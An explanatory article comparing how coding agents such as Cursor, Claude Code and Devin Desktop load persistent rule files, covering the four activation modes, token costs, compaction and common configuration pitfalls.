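# Rule activation modes in coding agents: always-on, file-triggered, agent-requested and manual instructions

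## Persistent instructions and the four ways they are activated

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read a project's files, run commands and edit code in response to requests in ordinary language. Examples include Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cognition's Devin Desktop (formerly Windsurf). All three accept *rules*, instructions saved in a file or setting that the program can give the model without the user retyping them. A rule may be as short as "use bun, not npm". Developers choose each rule's *activation mode*, the condition under which its full text reaches the model.

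The same four modes recur across products from different vendors. An *always-on* rule is present in every session. A *file-triggered* rule is added when the agent works with a file whose path matches a pattern. With an *agent-requested* rule, the model sees only a short description and decides whether to open the rest. A *manual* rule is added only when the user names it. JetBrains AI Assistant 2026.1, for example, offers all four.

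### Why the instructions have to be written down

A language model retains nothing from one response to the next, and Cursor's *Rules*, an undated documentation page, gives this as the reason rules exist. The model appears to remember a conversation because the *harness*, the program that assembles its input and runs its tools, sends it the conversation so far each time. (Some papers use "harness" to mean the instruction files instead.) If the model outputs a request to read a file, the harness reads the file, adds its contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation again.

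All of this has to fit in the *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, as of November 2026 the window holds the conversation, file contents, command output, instruction files and loaded skills, and each new session starts without the history of earlier ones. A developer who explained in one session that the tests need a local database will have to explain it again in the next, unless the explanation is saved where the harness will find it.

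An agent can learn a lot from reading the code, but it can't easily infer a preference that the code doesn't show or a convention that half the code violates. In October 2026, Anthropic advised users to write an instruction down when the agent makes the same mistake twice, or when they retype a correction from the last session. Claude Code and Devin Desktop can also store notes that the model writes for itself. Cognition's *Memories & Rules* (July 2026) recommended rules over such notes for knowledge that the agent should reuse reliably, because a team can share rules, keep them under version control and decide when they apply.

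### What a rule file looks like

Claude Code reads instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md at the root of a project. Many agents read AGENTS.md, a shared format for the same purpose. According to the format's website, it is a README for agents, and more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. Cursor keeps its project rules as separate files in the .cursor/rules folder.

Most of these files hold many instructions. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) extracted 7,310 directives from 325 rule files in 83 open-source projects, about 22 per file. Harnesses generally activate whole files rather than single directives, so a directive that matters everywhere can sit in a file that loads only sometimes, and one that matters only sometimes can sit in a file that always loads.

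A rule file often opens with *frontmatter*, a block of settings between two lines of dashes, where the developer declares the activation mode. Here is an invented example in Cursor's format:

```
---
globs: src/payments/**/*.ts
alwaysApply: false
---
Store amounts of money as whole cents, never as decimals.
```

The first setting is a *glob*, a file-path pattern in which asterisks stand for any name. This one matches every TypeScript file under src/payments, at any depth. The text meant for the model follows the second row of dashes. Files without frontmatter get their mode from their location. In Devin Desktop, as of July 2026, an AGENTS.md at the root was always-on, while one in a subdirectory applied only to work in that directory.

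A *skill* is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which describes a procedure such as a release checklist. The folder sometimes also holds scripts and templates. According to Agent Skills, the site of the open format, skills load in stages. At startup the agent receives each skill's name and description. When a task matches the description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md, then follows the instructions, opening other files as needed. Skills are therefore agent-requested by default, though users can also call one by name.

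### The four modes, by what the model can see

| Mode | In the context from the start | What brings in the full text | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-on | The full text | The start of the session | The developer, in advance |
| File-triggered | Nothing | Work with a file that matches the pattern | The harness, by comparing paths |
| Agent-requested | A short description | The model opens the file | The model |
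| Manual | Nothing | The user names the rule | The user |

If the rule about cents is always-on, it is in the model's context even when the agent is correcting a typo in the documentation. If it is file-triggered, it enters the context when the agent opens a file such as src/payments/refund.ts. If it is agent-requested, the context at first contains only a line such as "how this project represents money", and the model must recognize that the line is relevant to its task before requesting the full rule. If it is manual, it has no effect until someone types its name.

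The last column of the table simplifies what happens in practice. A harness matches paths mechanically, but the model usually chooses which files to open and in what order, so its choices also affect whether and when a file-triggered rule loads. If the agent settles on a design before it opens any payment file, it does so without the rule.

Products also combine modes. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on pruning the rules and skills of coding agents, describes skills in Claude Code whose descriptions become visible only after the agent has worked with a matching file. The model must then choose to open the skill's body. The paper also separates text that the harness *loads* from text that the agent must *choose*. This distinction matters more for reliability than the names vendors give their settings.

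### Token cost against absence

An always-on rule is included in every request to the model, so a rule of *L* tokens adds *L* × *n* tokens to what the model processes in a session of *n* requests. An agent-requested rule with a description of *d* tokens adds only *d* × *n* if the model never opens it. If the model opens it at request *k*, the full text remains in the conversation afterwards, and the total becomes *d* × *n* + *L* × (*n* − *k*). A file-triggered rule adds nothing until it is triggered at request *k*, and *L* × (*n* − *k*) after that.

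If a rule has 300 tokens, its description has 20 and a session has 40 requests, always-on loading uses 12,000 tokens in total. An agent-requested rule uses 800 if the model never opens it and 9,800 if the model opens it at the tenth request, so most of the saving comes from sessions in which the model never opens the rule. Descriptions also use tokens, and Anthropic's illustration of a typical Claude Code session allots 450 to the list of available skills.

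A small set of always-on rules takes up little of the context window. Twenty rules of 300 tokens use 6,000 tokens, which is 3% of a 200,000-token window and 0.6% of the million-token windows that Anthropic listed for many of its models in November 2026. A more serious objection is that irrelevant text weakens the model's response to relevant text. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) makes this claim about CLAUDE.md files and recommends keeping them under 200 lines, and Cognition also warns that long rules dilute the agent's attention. Both companies offer this as advice, without measurements. However, Cai and colleagues cite experiments by McMillan and colleagues in which the length, structure and placement of instructions made a negligible difference to compliance.

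Conditional loading carries the opposite risk, that the rule is absent when the agent needs it. Suppose a developer asks for a monthly revenue report and the agent writes it in src/reports. The pattern on the cents rule doesn't match that folder, so the file-triggered version loads only if the agent also opens a payment file. The agent-requested version loads only if the model connects revenue with the rule's description. The manual version loads only if the user remembers that the rule exists, and typing the instruction would then be almost as easy.

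Token use is also easier to notice than a missed rule. Developers can count tokens, but a rule that fails to match typically produces no error, and the resulting code may run with decimals in it until a reviewer objects. Always-on loading seems worthwhile for a short rule that would cause serious problems if broken, since it adds few tokens. A long deployment procedure that the team uses once a month is much better suited to a skill.

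### Compaction, and whether a loaded rule is still there

Long sessions fill the context window. The usual remedy is *compaction*, in which the harness replaces earlier messages with a shorter summary. Claude Code does this automatically as the conversation nears the limit, and users can also trigger it themselves. Anthropic states that the summary keeps the user's requests and key code snippets but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

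So for every rule, we need to ask whether it is still in the context three hours later, as well as whether it entered at all. A summary might preserve the cents rule word for word, omit it, or shorten it to "follow the payment conventions", which is no help to a model whose context no longer contains them.

Some harnesses therefore use *re-injection*, which puts an instruction's original text back into the context after compaction. This works only for text stored in a file. A *conversation-only instruction*, such as "leave the refund code alone today" typed in chat, remains only to the extent that the summary includes it. Stored rules also return at different times. In Claude Code, as of Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, the CLAUDE.md at the project root returns immediately after compaction, whereas a file-triggered rule returns only when the agent next encounters a matching file. A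 developer who picks a mode to save tokens is also choosing, perhaps without knowing it, when the rule returns after compaction in a long session.

### Available, in context, followed

When an agent breaks a rule, the developer sees only the wrong code. The cause may be at any of several points, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to each.

A rule is *available* if the harness can find it and determine when to load it. A file can exist without being available. For example, Cursor ignores .md files in .cursor/rules because project rules there must end in .mdc. Vendor documentation and source code are the best evidence of availability because they specify which locations and settings the harness recognises. Studies of public repositories show which files developers write, but repositories don't record what any model received.

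A rule is *in context* if its text is part of what the model receives when it acts. Researchers can check this in session logs and records of the model's input. Claude Code's /context command lists the instruction files loaded at launch, and developers can have Claude Code log each later load with the reason. For agent-requested text, researchers can count how often the model opens the file. In *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), a study of how revisions to skills change agents' behaviour, two models opened the skill in 88% and 89% of runs. They may not have received the whole text, because the test environment showed only the first and last 2,000 characters of anything the agents read. Compaction can also remove text that was in context earlier.

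A rule is *followed* if the agent's actions and code comply with it. Loading a rule doesn't guarantee this. The agents in *Agent Skill Evolution* did not always act on a rule they had opened, and Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context rather than enforced configuration. For actions that must never happen, it points users to hooks, which are commands the harness runs at fixed moments regardless of what the model decides. Compliance can also decline over time, apart from any effect of compaction. According to Cai and colleagues, McMillan and colleagues found that it declined as an agent generated more code within one session.

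Measuring whether an agent follows a rule requires inspecting what it did. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses rules narrow enough for a judge to mark each one as passed, failed or not applicable from the record of a run. It also labels each rule by whether the rule agrees with, opposes or is neutral towards what models do without instruction. These labels are useful because an agent that stores money in cents may be following a rule or may have done so anyway, and only a comparison with unprompted behaviour can show which.

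## Editors with a named mode for each rule: Cursor, Devin Desktop and others

Cursor and Devin Desktop are code editors with a built-in agent that let developers choose any of the four modes for each rule file. Devin Desktop has one setting that names the mode. Cursor determines the mode from three settings, so developers can more easily select one they didn't intend.

### How Cursor works out a rule's mode

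Cursor's menu offers Always Apply, Apply to Specific Files, Apply Intelligently (its name for agent-requested) and Apply Manually. Behind the menu are three frontmatter fields, `alwaysApply`, `globs` and `description`, which developers can also edit by hand. Cursor documents the combinations in a table that amounts to four steps:

1. If `alwaysApply` is true, the rule is always-on, and Cursor ignores the other two fields.
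2. If `alwaysApply` is false and `globs` contains a pattern, the rule is file-triggered. Cursor attaches the full text when a matching file is in the context.
3. If `alwaysApply` is false, `globs` is empty and the rule has a description, the rule is agent-requested.
4. If `alwaysApply` is false and the other two fields are empty, the rule is manual. The user types @ and the rule's name to bring it in.

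Cursor doesn't say that it checks the conditions in this order, but that is the natural reading of the table. Cognition lists the conditions in the same order for Devin CLI, its command-line agent, which can read Cursor's rule files.

The documentation doesn't make clear how Cursor treats a rule with both a pattern and a description. In the table, the row for file-triggered rules has a dash under `description`. The always-on row also has dashes, with a note that Cursor ignores those fields, but the file-triggered row has no such note. Further down the page, Cursor states that whenever `alwaysApply` isn't true, the agent receives the description and decides whether to apply the rule. A literal reading of this includes file-triggered rules.

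The difference would matter if the cents rule had both fields and the agent was writing the revenue report in src/reports, which the pattern doesn't cover. Unless the agent opened a payment file, the model could find the rule only if Cursor also showed it the rule's description.

Devin CLI follows the narrower reading and treats a Cursor rule as agent-requested only when the rule has a description and no pattern. A forum post about Cursor 0.45, *A Deep Dive into Cursor Rules (> 0.45)*, provides some evidence for the wider reading. It reproduces what its writer took to be part of Cursor's *system prompt*, the instructions that a harness places before the conversation. That text listed rules by name and description, with a note that some of them might attach automatically through their patterns. The post is one user's account of a version from early 2025, so it doesn't establish how Cursor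 behaves now. A developer who wants both routes, whichever reading is correct, could write two files, one with a pattern and one with a description.

Leaving a field empty can also change a rule's mode. If a developer intends a rule to be agent-requested but forgets the description, its settings match those of a manual rule. For troubleshooting, Cursor advises checking that the description exists.

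Cursor never applies these steps to a rule file that ends in .md instead of .mdc, and it gives no warning. Its documentation includes one such file, api-guidelines.md, in a sample folder. Colleagues could read and edit that file without the model ever receiving it. The Customize panel lists all rules with their status, so looking for a missing entry there is probably the quickest way to notice the problem. Devin CLI accepts both extensions from the same folder, so api-guidelines.md can work in Devin CLI but have no effect in Cursor.

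File patterns can also fail silently. In Cursor, `*.ts` matches only TypeScript files at the root of the project, while `**/*.ts` matches them in any folder. A rule with the first pattern will never attach in a project that keeps all its code under `src`.

### A session with Cursor's four sample rules

Cursor's documentation gives a sample rule for each of the four modes. The samples cover generated files, components in React (a library for building user interfaces), RPC services (functions that other programs call over a network) and database migrations (scripts that change a database's structure).

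| Sample rule | Setting that determines its mode | Some of its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Generated files | `alwaysApply: true` | Never modify files in dist/ or build/; read the relevant source when unsure |
| React components | `globs: src/components/**/*.tsx` | Use named exports; keep components under 200 lines |
| RPC services | `description: RPC service conventions and patterns for the backend` | Put each service in its own file under src/services/; return structured errors |
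| Database migrations | None beyond `alwaysApply: false` | Make every migration reversible; never alter a column's type in place |

Suppose a developer asks for a loading indicator in src/components/InvoiceList.tsx. At the start of the session, the model has the full text of the generated-files rule and the one-line description of the RPC rule. Once InvoiceList.tsx is in the context, Cursor attaches the React rule because the file's path matches the rule's pattern. Nothing in the context shows the model that a rule about migrations exists.

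The developer then asks for a service that returns overdue invoices. The RPC rule tells the agent to put services under src/services/, but this path is in the body of the rule, and Cursor compares file paths only with `globs`, so creating src/services/overdue.ts doesn't trigger the rule. The model has to connect the request with the rule's description and open the rule. The word "service" makes that fairly likely. A request to "let the billing page fetch overdue invoices" would require the same code but give the model a weaker cue.

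Meanwhile the React rule is probably still in the context. InvoiceList.tsx is part of the conversation, so the condition for attaching the rule still holds, and Cursor's documentation describes no step that removes it. The agent would then write backend code with instructions about CSS files in its context.

Finally, the developer asks the agent to change the due_date column from text to a date. The migrations rule forbids doing this in place and requires a new column, a copy of the data, and a separate migration that drops the old column. The model doesn't receive the rule unless the developer types its name. Without it, the model may well write a single statement that alters the column. It could still make the migration reversible, as the rule also requires, by copying the form of earlier migrations.

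| Moment in the session | Generated files | React components | RPC services | Database migrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Full text | Absent | Description | Absent |
| Editing InvoiceList.tsx | Full text | Full text | Description | Absent |
| Adding the service | Full text | Full text, probably | Full text if the model opens it | Absent |
| Writing the migration | Full text | Full text, probably | Full text if opened earlier | Full text only if the user names it |

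Manual activation seems a poor choice for the migrations rule, since the developer has to remember the rule and a mistake could damage data. A pattern such as `migrations/**` would be better, but a new migration isn't in the context until the agent has written it, so the rule might load after the first draft unless the agent opened an older migration first. With a description such as "Use when creating or changing a database migration", the agent would at least see the description before it starts writing.

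### Devin Desktop's trigger values

In Devin Desktop, each rule file in a project has a field called `trigger`, and its value is the name of a mode. Cognition's *Memories & Rules* sets out what each value did in July 2026 for Cascade, the editor's original agent:

| Value of `trigger` | Where the text goes | Context cost |
|---|---|---|
| always_on | Full text in the system prompt | Full text with every message |
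| model_decision | Description in the system prompt; Cascade reads the rule file if it judges the description relevant | Description with every message; full text on demand |
| glob | Applied when Cascade reads or edits a matching file | Only when the agent touches matching files |
| manual | Not in the system prompt; the user types @ and the rule's name | Only when the user names the rule |

Neither the description nor the pattern determines a rule's mode here, so having both doesn't make the mode ambiguous. The condition for file-triggered rules is also more definite than Cursor's. Reading or editing a matching file triggers the rule, whereas Cursor's phrase "in context" doesn't specify how the file got there.

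Cognition limits each project rule file to 12,000 characters. A separate global file, which applies to all of a user's projects, is always-on, has no frontmatter, and is limited to 6,000 characters. At the usual estimate of four characters per token, these limits are about 3,000 and 1,500 tokens. Over 40 requests, one always-on project file at the limit would add about 120,000 tokens to what the model processes. Cognition doesn't state whether Cascade cuts off a longer file or rejects it. Cursor documents no comparable limit and only advises keeping rules under 500 lines.

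These details may already be out of date. Cognition's *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop* (2026) announced a rewritten agent, Devin Local, as Cascade's successor and said Cascade would be available only through July 1. Cognition now states that Devin Local uses the same rule format as Devin CLI. The CLI's rules page, Cognition's *Rules & AGENTS.md*, lists five trigger values (the original four and `agent`) but only four kinds of activation, so `agent` is presumably another name for `model_decision`. The page gives no character limits. Cognition's *Devin Desktop FAQ* confirmed in November 2026 that the four modes remained.

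Cognition now recommends skills over rules wherever possible, and suggests a short rule that tells the model which skill to use when. The rule is always-on and the skills are agent-requested. The model may still fail to follow the rule, but an explicit instruction, such as to use a certain skill for releases, is a stronger cue than that skill's description in a list.

### How AGENTS.md gets a mode from its location

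Devin Desktop passed all AGENTS.md files for Cascade to the same engine as its other rules, which made a root file always-on and limited each of the others to its own directory. According to Cognition's page on AGENTS.md, it automatically gave each file in a subdirectory a pattern made of the directory's name followed by `/**`.

Cognition's sample project has an AGENTS.md at the root and others in frontend, frontend/src/components, backend and docs. If the agent edits frontend/src/components/Button.tsx, that path matches the patterns for frontend and components, so the model receives those two files and the root file, but not the backend or docs files. Cursor treats nested files similarly. It combines them with those from parent directories and gives precedence to the more specific instructions.

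Other tools handle the same AGENTS.md file differently. *Steering*, updated in October 2026, states that Amazon's coding agent Kiro always includes AGENTS.md files, and it makes no exception for those in subdirectories. An AGENTS.md file in services/api therefore loads in every Kiro session, whereas Cursor loads it only for work in that folder. According to VS Code's documentation, when OpenAI's Codex runs inside Microsoft's editor, it loads the instructions along the path from the root to the directory where the session started, and opening a file elsewhere does not change which instructions it loads.

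Zed, another code editor, might not read a project's AGENTS.md. Zed's *Instructions* lists nine file names and states that the editor uses the first one it finds in a project. The old .cursorrules file is second on the list and AGENTS.md is seventh. If a team has moved its instructions to AGENTS.md but left an outdated .cursorrules behind, Zed's agent gets the outdated instructions.

### Six other products

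Products that offer file-triggered rules differ on what counts as working with a file. In JetBrains AI Assistant 2026.1, a rule applies when a file referenced in the chat matches the pattern, according to JetBrains' *Configure project rules*. Cline, an open-source coding agent, considers many more files. Its documentation lists paths in the user's message, open tabs, visible files, files the agent has already changed and files it is about to edit. Including pending edits should allow rules to activate for newly created files, such as migrations. Including open tabs means that a file left open from the previous day can activate a rule.

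Cline also warns that a request to "update `src/services/user.ts`" reliably triggers path-based rules, while "update the user service" may not. Although the path comparison is mechanical, whether a rule activates still depends on how the user phrases the task.

GitHub Copilot uses the `applyTo` field for file-triggered instructions. A separate file, `copilot-instructions.md`, applies to the whole repository, and GitHub states that Copilot uses both when a path matches. VS Code can also load an instructions file based on its description, but only in Local sessions, and Microsoft plans to remove Local sessions in February 2027. After that, Copilot users in VS Code will need a skill if they want the model to decide when to load instructions. They can also attach an instructions file to a single request by hand.

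Cline's rules are either always-on or file-triggered. The agent can't request a rule and users can't call one by name, but users can switch each rule on or off. A developer who wants a rule for one task can turn it on, but must remember to turn it off afterward. Agentforce Vibes, Salesforce's coding agent, has the same two modes and the same kind of switch. Salesforce uses skills for on-demand instructions.

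Zed has no file-triggered mode. Its instruction files are always-on, and its skills can be agent-requested or manual. Zed's *Skills* describes a catalogue of skill names and descriptions in the system prompt, from which the model can choose. By default, the user must approve the model's choice before it loads a skill that they created or installed. The user can also hide a skill from the model and call it only by name. The catalogue is limited to 50 KB, and Zed drops skills that don't fit and shows a warning.

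| Product and date of documentation | Always-on | File-triggered | Agent-requested | Manual | Modes that rules lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetBrains AI Assistant (March 2026) | Always | By file patterns | By model decision | Manually | None |
| Kiro (October 2026) | always | fileMatch | auto | manual | None |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code (November 2026) | Project-wide file | applyTo | Local sessions only | Attach the file | Agent-requested, outside Local sessions |
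| Cline (November 2026) | No frontmatter | paths | None | On/off switch only | Agent-requested, manual |
| Zed (undated) | Instruction files | None | Skills | Skills called by name | File-triggered; the last two modes exist only as skills |
| Agentforce Vibes (undated) | Always | File pattern | Left to skills | On/off switch only | Agent-requested, manual |

Kiro's `auto` mode may not belong under agent-requested, because the documentation doesn't specify whether the main model or a separate step decides which files to include. Kiro matches the user's request against the description of each `auto` file and includes matching files automatically, which the documentation compares to skills. Versions 1 and 2 of the command-line tool only partially support Kiro's modes, and a custom agent receives no steering files (Kiro's name for rules) unless its configuration lists them.

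The products also differ in how they treat a rule that declares no mode. JetBrains, Kiro and Cline treat it as always-on. A Cursor rule with `alwaysApply: false` and nothing else is manual. In Copilot's automated code review, a path-specific file without `applyTo` had no effect, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025). If a team copies its rule files from Cline to another tool and changes only the names, instructions that loaded every time could end up never loading.

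Cline handles broken frontmatter sensibly. If it can't parse a rule's settings, it activates the rule anyway and leaves the raw text visible. This uses some unnecessary tokens but leaves a visible clue to the problem, which is usually better than having the rule disappear without notice.

### How the names changed

Cursor first kept project rules in a single root file, .cursorrules, which combined instructions for different parts of a project. In early 2025 it introduced the .cursor/rules folder, with separate .mdc files. In its early documentation of that system, Cursor described file patterns and "semantic descriptions" and said it would eventually remove .cursorrules.

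In September 2025, Cursor's documentation called the four modes Always, Auto Attached, Agent Requested and Manual. Cursor has since renamed Auto Attached to Apply to Specific Files and Agent Requested to Apply Intelligently. The older names describe the mechanism better, and "Intelligently" obscures that the model has only a description to base its decision on. The frontmatter fields kept their names, so the renaming alone doesn't require edits to rule files, and much of the advice written for the old menu is still usable.

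Windsurf became Devin Desktop on June 2, 2026. Windsurf's *Memories & Rules* had the same four trigger values and character limits in May. The preferred folder changed from .windsurf/rules to .devin/rules, but the editor still reads the old one.

Zed made a larger change. As of February 2026, Zed's *Using Rules* described a library in which default rules loaded in every conversation and users added others by name. Zed introduced skills on May 27 (*Releases*, 2026), and its documentation now directs users to turn on-demand rules into skills. This can shift the decision to load an instruction from the user to the model, because a skill appears in the model's catalogue unless the developer hides it.

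### What documentation can and cannot show

Documentation is good evidence of which settings exist, but weaker evidence of what the product does. Cognition's trigger table still described Cascade in July 2026, the month the company was due to retire it, and Cursor's page lets the same frontmatter be read two ways. Users also report rules that don't load when the documentation implies they should.

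Even accurate documentation usually omits the text that the harness puts around a rule. In the system prompt that the forum post attributed to Cursor 0.45, the text introducing the loaded rules included the instruction "do not use them if they seem unrelated". If that is correct, an always-on rule was always in the context, but the model was allowed to ignore it. A developer would not expect this from Cursor's description of always-on rules.

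Some vendors explain how to check which rules were active in a particular session. In VS Code, the list of instructions shows whether a file is available, and the references shown with a response can help establish whether the file was in the context. A developer has to review the changes to find out whether the agent followed it. JetBrains shows the applied rules among a response's attachments, and Cline displays a notice when a conditional rule activates.

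A cruder check, which the forum post's writer used in Cursor, is to add a rule that tells the model to print a fixed phrase. If the phrase appears, the rule was in the context and the model followed it. If it doesn't appear, the developer can't tell whether the rule was missing from the context or the model didn't follow it.

None of these vendors documents how often the model opens an agent-requested rule whose description fits the task, which would be the most useful number for this mode.

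## How Claude Code divides instructions between files, scoped rules and skills

In Claude Code, an instruction's activation mode depends on where the developer saves it and, in some cases, on a frontmatter field; no setting names the mode. For example, the cents rule is always-on in the root CLAUDE.md, file-triggered in a rule file with a path pattern, and agent-requested or manual in a skill.

| Where the text is | Mode | What brings in the full text |
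|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md in the starting directory or above it | Always-on | The start of the session |
| File in `.claude/rules` without `paths` | Always-on | The start of the session |
| File in `.claude/rules` with `paths` | File-triggered | Work with a matching file |
| CLAUDE.md in a subdirectory | File-triggered | Work with another file in that subdirectory |
| Skill | Agent-requested or manual | The model or the user invokes it |
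| Skill with `user-invocable: false` | Agent-requested | The model invokes it |
| Skill with `disable-model-invocation: true` | Manual | The user invokes it |
| Skill with `paths` | File-triggered, then agent-requested | Work with a matching file, then the model's choice |

According to Anthropic, whose documentation covered version 2.1.309 in late 2026, `paths` is the only field that Claude Code reads from a rule file. Rules therefore can't be agent-requested, and a developer who wants the model to choose has to write a skill. The file-triggered version of the cents rule looks like this:

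```
---
paths:
  - "src/payments/**/*.ts"
---
Store amounts of money as whole cents, never as decimals.
```

Claude Code ignores any other field without an error, which can surprise developers moving from Cursor. If someone copies the Cursor version of this rule into `.claude/rules` and changes only the extension to .md, Claude Code ignores `globs` and `alwaysApply`. Since the file has no `paths`, the rule loads in every session. The `/init` command, which generates a starting CLAUDE.md, can have the same effect because it copies relevant parts of existing Cursor rules into that file. In both cases, the rule still reaches the model but uses more tokens than intended.

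Whether a CLAUDE.md file is always-on or file-triggered also depends on where the developer starts Claude Code. For example, packages/billing/CLAUDE.md is file-triggered if they start at the project root, but always-on if they start inside packages/billing. If they start in packages/web, the billing file is neither above nor below the starting directory, and Anthropic describes no way for it to load automatically.

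### Skills and who can invoke them

According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, Claude Code cuts off a skill's description and optional trigger phrases after a combined 1,536 characters. If the description is missing, Claude Code uses the first non-empty line of the body. If that line is just the heading "Notes", the model would have almost no information for deciding when to use the skill. In Cursor, omitting the description makes a rule manual.

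Setting `disable-model-invocation: true` removes the skill's description from the context. Anthropic recommends this for procedures with side effects, such as deployments. If the model tries to invoke the skill anyway, Claude Code blocks the call and tells the model not to carry out the same steps another way.

A user can loosen this restriction for one message by how they phrase it. A message that begins with `/deploy staging` runs the skill directly. If the command appears later, as in "Go ahead and /deploy to staging", the model is allowed to run the skill while responding, and it judges from the wording whether the user asked for that. Leaving out the slash lets a user discuss the skill without giving this permission.

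Developers can also change a skill's mode in their own settings without editing the skill. One option shows the model only the skill's name, another makes the skill manual, and a third turns it off. The file in the repository therefore doesn't always show which mode a developer is using.

Anthropic states that Claude Code automatically loads a skill with `paths` only when the agent is working with matching files. The statement doesn't make clear whether the agent can see the skill's description beforehand. If the description appears only after a match, as *Cortex* reports, a skill about refunds with the pattern `src/payments/**` can't help an agent that is planning a refund feature but hasn't yet opened a payment file.

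Skills stored below the starting directory work similarly. According to the documentation, a skill in apps/web/.claude/skills becomes available when the agent first reads or edits a file in apps/web, and it stays available for the rest of the session. Until then, even the user can't call it by name, but since version 2.1.257 the user can load it sooner by running `/add-dir` with the subdirectory's path.

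Since version 2.1.286, Claude Code's built-in commit instructions include running any project or personal skill named `verify` or `simplify` that the model is allowed to invoke. The model runs the skill before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests. The skill's body is still agent-requested, but the model has an explicit instruction for when to open it, similar to the short always-on rule that Cognition suggests for pointing to a skill.

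### Loading order and imports

At the start of a session, Claude Code collects the CLAUDE.md files from the starting directory and every directory above it, and joins them in order from the filesystem root down. If a developer starts in foo/bar, the model receives foo/CLAUDE.md before foo/bar/CLAUDE.md. A CLAUDE.local.md, meant for personal notes that the developer doesn't commit, comes directly after the CLAUDE.md in the same directory. The user's instructions for all projects, in ~/.claude/CLAUDE.md, come before the project's instructions.

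Claude Code adds each later file's text after the earlier text without replacing it. If a personal rule specifies tabs and a project rule specifies spaces, the loading order doesn't determine which one the model follows. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* described project rules as having higher priority than a user's personal rules because they load later. The newer documentation drops this claim and warns that the model may follow either one when they conflict, which seems more accurate.

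CLAUDE.md files can import other files. A line containing `@docs/payments.md` inserts that file's full text whenever the CLAUDE.md loads, and imported files can import others, up to four levels deep. Splitting a long CLAUDE.md this way makes it easier to maintain but saves no tokens.

If the developer puts backticks around `@docs/payments.md`, Claude Code treats it as ordinary text instead of importing the file, and the contents enter the context only if the model opens the file. This in effect turns an always-on instruction into an agent-requested one. A path in quotation marks isn't imported either, and an unescaped space ends the path early.

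Claude Code needs the user's approval to load files from outside the starting directory that a project's instruction files import, and it asks only once per project. If the user declines, these imports stay disabled, so a developer who declined months ago may still be missing instructions that the rest of the team receives.

### When Claude Code reads AGENTS.md

As of June 2026, Claude Code didn't read AGENTS.md unless a CLAUDE.md imported it or linked to it. Since version 2.1.277, it can read the file directly, but by default only if the starting directory and the directories above it contain no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md. The user's ~/.claude/CLAUDE.md, an organization's managed CLAUDE.md and the files in `.claude/rules` don't count for this check and load alongside AGENTS.md.

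If a team keeps its conventions in AGENTS.md and one developer creates a CLAUDE.local.md containing only the address of a test server, Claude Code reads the personal file instead of AGENTS.md. That developer's agent then loses all of the team's conventions, and colleagues won't see the cause in the repository because the personal file isn't committed. A forgotten CLAUDE.md in a folder above the repository also stops Claude Code from reading AGENTS.md.

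The developer can fix this by changing the "Project instructions" setting so that Claude Code reads both kinds of file, or the team can add a CLAUDE.md that imports AGENTS.md. If they do both, Claude Code won't load the text twice. The import is probably safer for a team, since it also works in older versions and doesn't depend on each developer's settings.

In subdirectories, AGENTS.md loads in fewer situations than CLAUDE.md. A CLAUDE.md in services/api loads when the agent reads, writes or edits another file there. An AGENTS.md there loads only when the agent opens a file in the directory with the Read tool, and only if services/api itself has no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md. According to the documentation, an agent that creates a new file in services/api without reading anything there would receive a CLAUDE.md but not an AGENTS.md.

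### What triggers a path-scoped rule

A rule with `paths` loads when the agent uses the Read, Write or Edit tool on a matching file. It also loads when the agent views a matching file with a shell command that Claude Code counts as a read, such as `cat` or `head` on a single file.

The June 2026 documentation described path-scoped rules as loading when the agent reads matching files, and didn't mention writing or shell commands. The newer documentation gives no version number for the change, so it is unclear whether the behaviour changed or Anthropic began describing existing behaviour more fully. A rule that depends on writes is therefore worth testing in older versions.

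Triggering rules on writes as well as reads matters mainly for new files, because an agent usually reads an existing file before changing it. If the agent creates src/payments/payout.ts, the Write call triggers the cents rule, but that call already contains the first draft, so the rule loads too late to affect it, as with Cursor's migrations rule. A developer who needs the rule earlier can make it always-on or ask the agent to read an existing payment file first.

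The list omits several other ways of working with a file. An agent that searches the project for "amount" can see the relevant lines of refund.ts without opening the file, and Anthropic doesn't mention search results as a trigger. A user can also attach a file by typing @ and its path. Anthropic says Claude Code normally inserts such a file without a tool call, so it's unclear whether attaching one triggers a rule.

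A scoped rule may also fail to load when the agent edits files through the shell. Anthropic's documentation refers to sessions in which Claude Code directs the model to edit files through Bash, the tool for running shell commands. The documented triggers include shell commands that read a file but not ones that change it. The rule therefore loads if the agent first views a payment file with `cat`, but it may never load if the agent runs a script that rewrites every payment file at once.

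Patterns can also fail to match for reasons that are hard to see. Square brackets in a glob match any one of the characters inside them, so `app/[id]/**` matches folders named `i` or `d`, not a folder named `[id]`. Some web frameworks use folder names like `[id]`, and developers have to escape the opening bracket with a backslash to match them. Braces list alternatives, as in `*.{ts,tsx}`, and a rule's braces can expand to at most 1,000 patterns in total. Claude Code leaves any pattern beyond that limit unexpanded and treats its braces as literal characters, so the pattern matches no files.

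Some teams keep rules in a common folder and link them into each project with *symlinks*, file-system entries that point to a file elsewhere. In June 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Code loads linked rules normally. According to the newer documentation, a link that points outside the starting directory needs the same approval as an external import, and even then Claude Code loads only rules without `paths`. A team that shares rules this way may therefore find that its always-on rules load but none of its file-triggered rules do. Anthropic suggests keeping shared rules in `~/.claude/rules` to avoid the approval step.

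### Where the text enters the conversation

Claude Code sends the contents of CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, whereas Cascade's always-on rules in Devin Desktop went into the system prompt. Anthropic mentions the placement of CLAUDE.md in its advice on instructions that the model doesn't follow, but gives no measurements of how much it matters. For text that should go in the system prompt, Anthropic offers a launch option, `--append-system-prompt`, which it considers better suited to scripts than to interactive work because it has to be passed at each launch.

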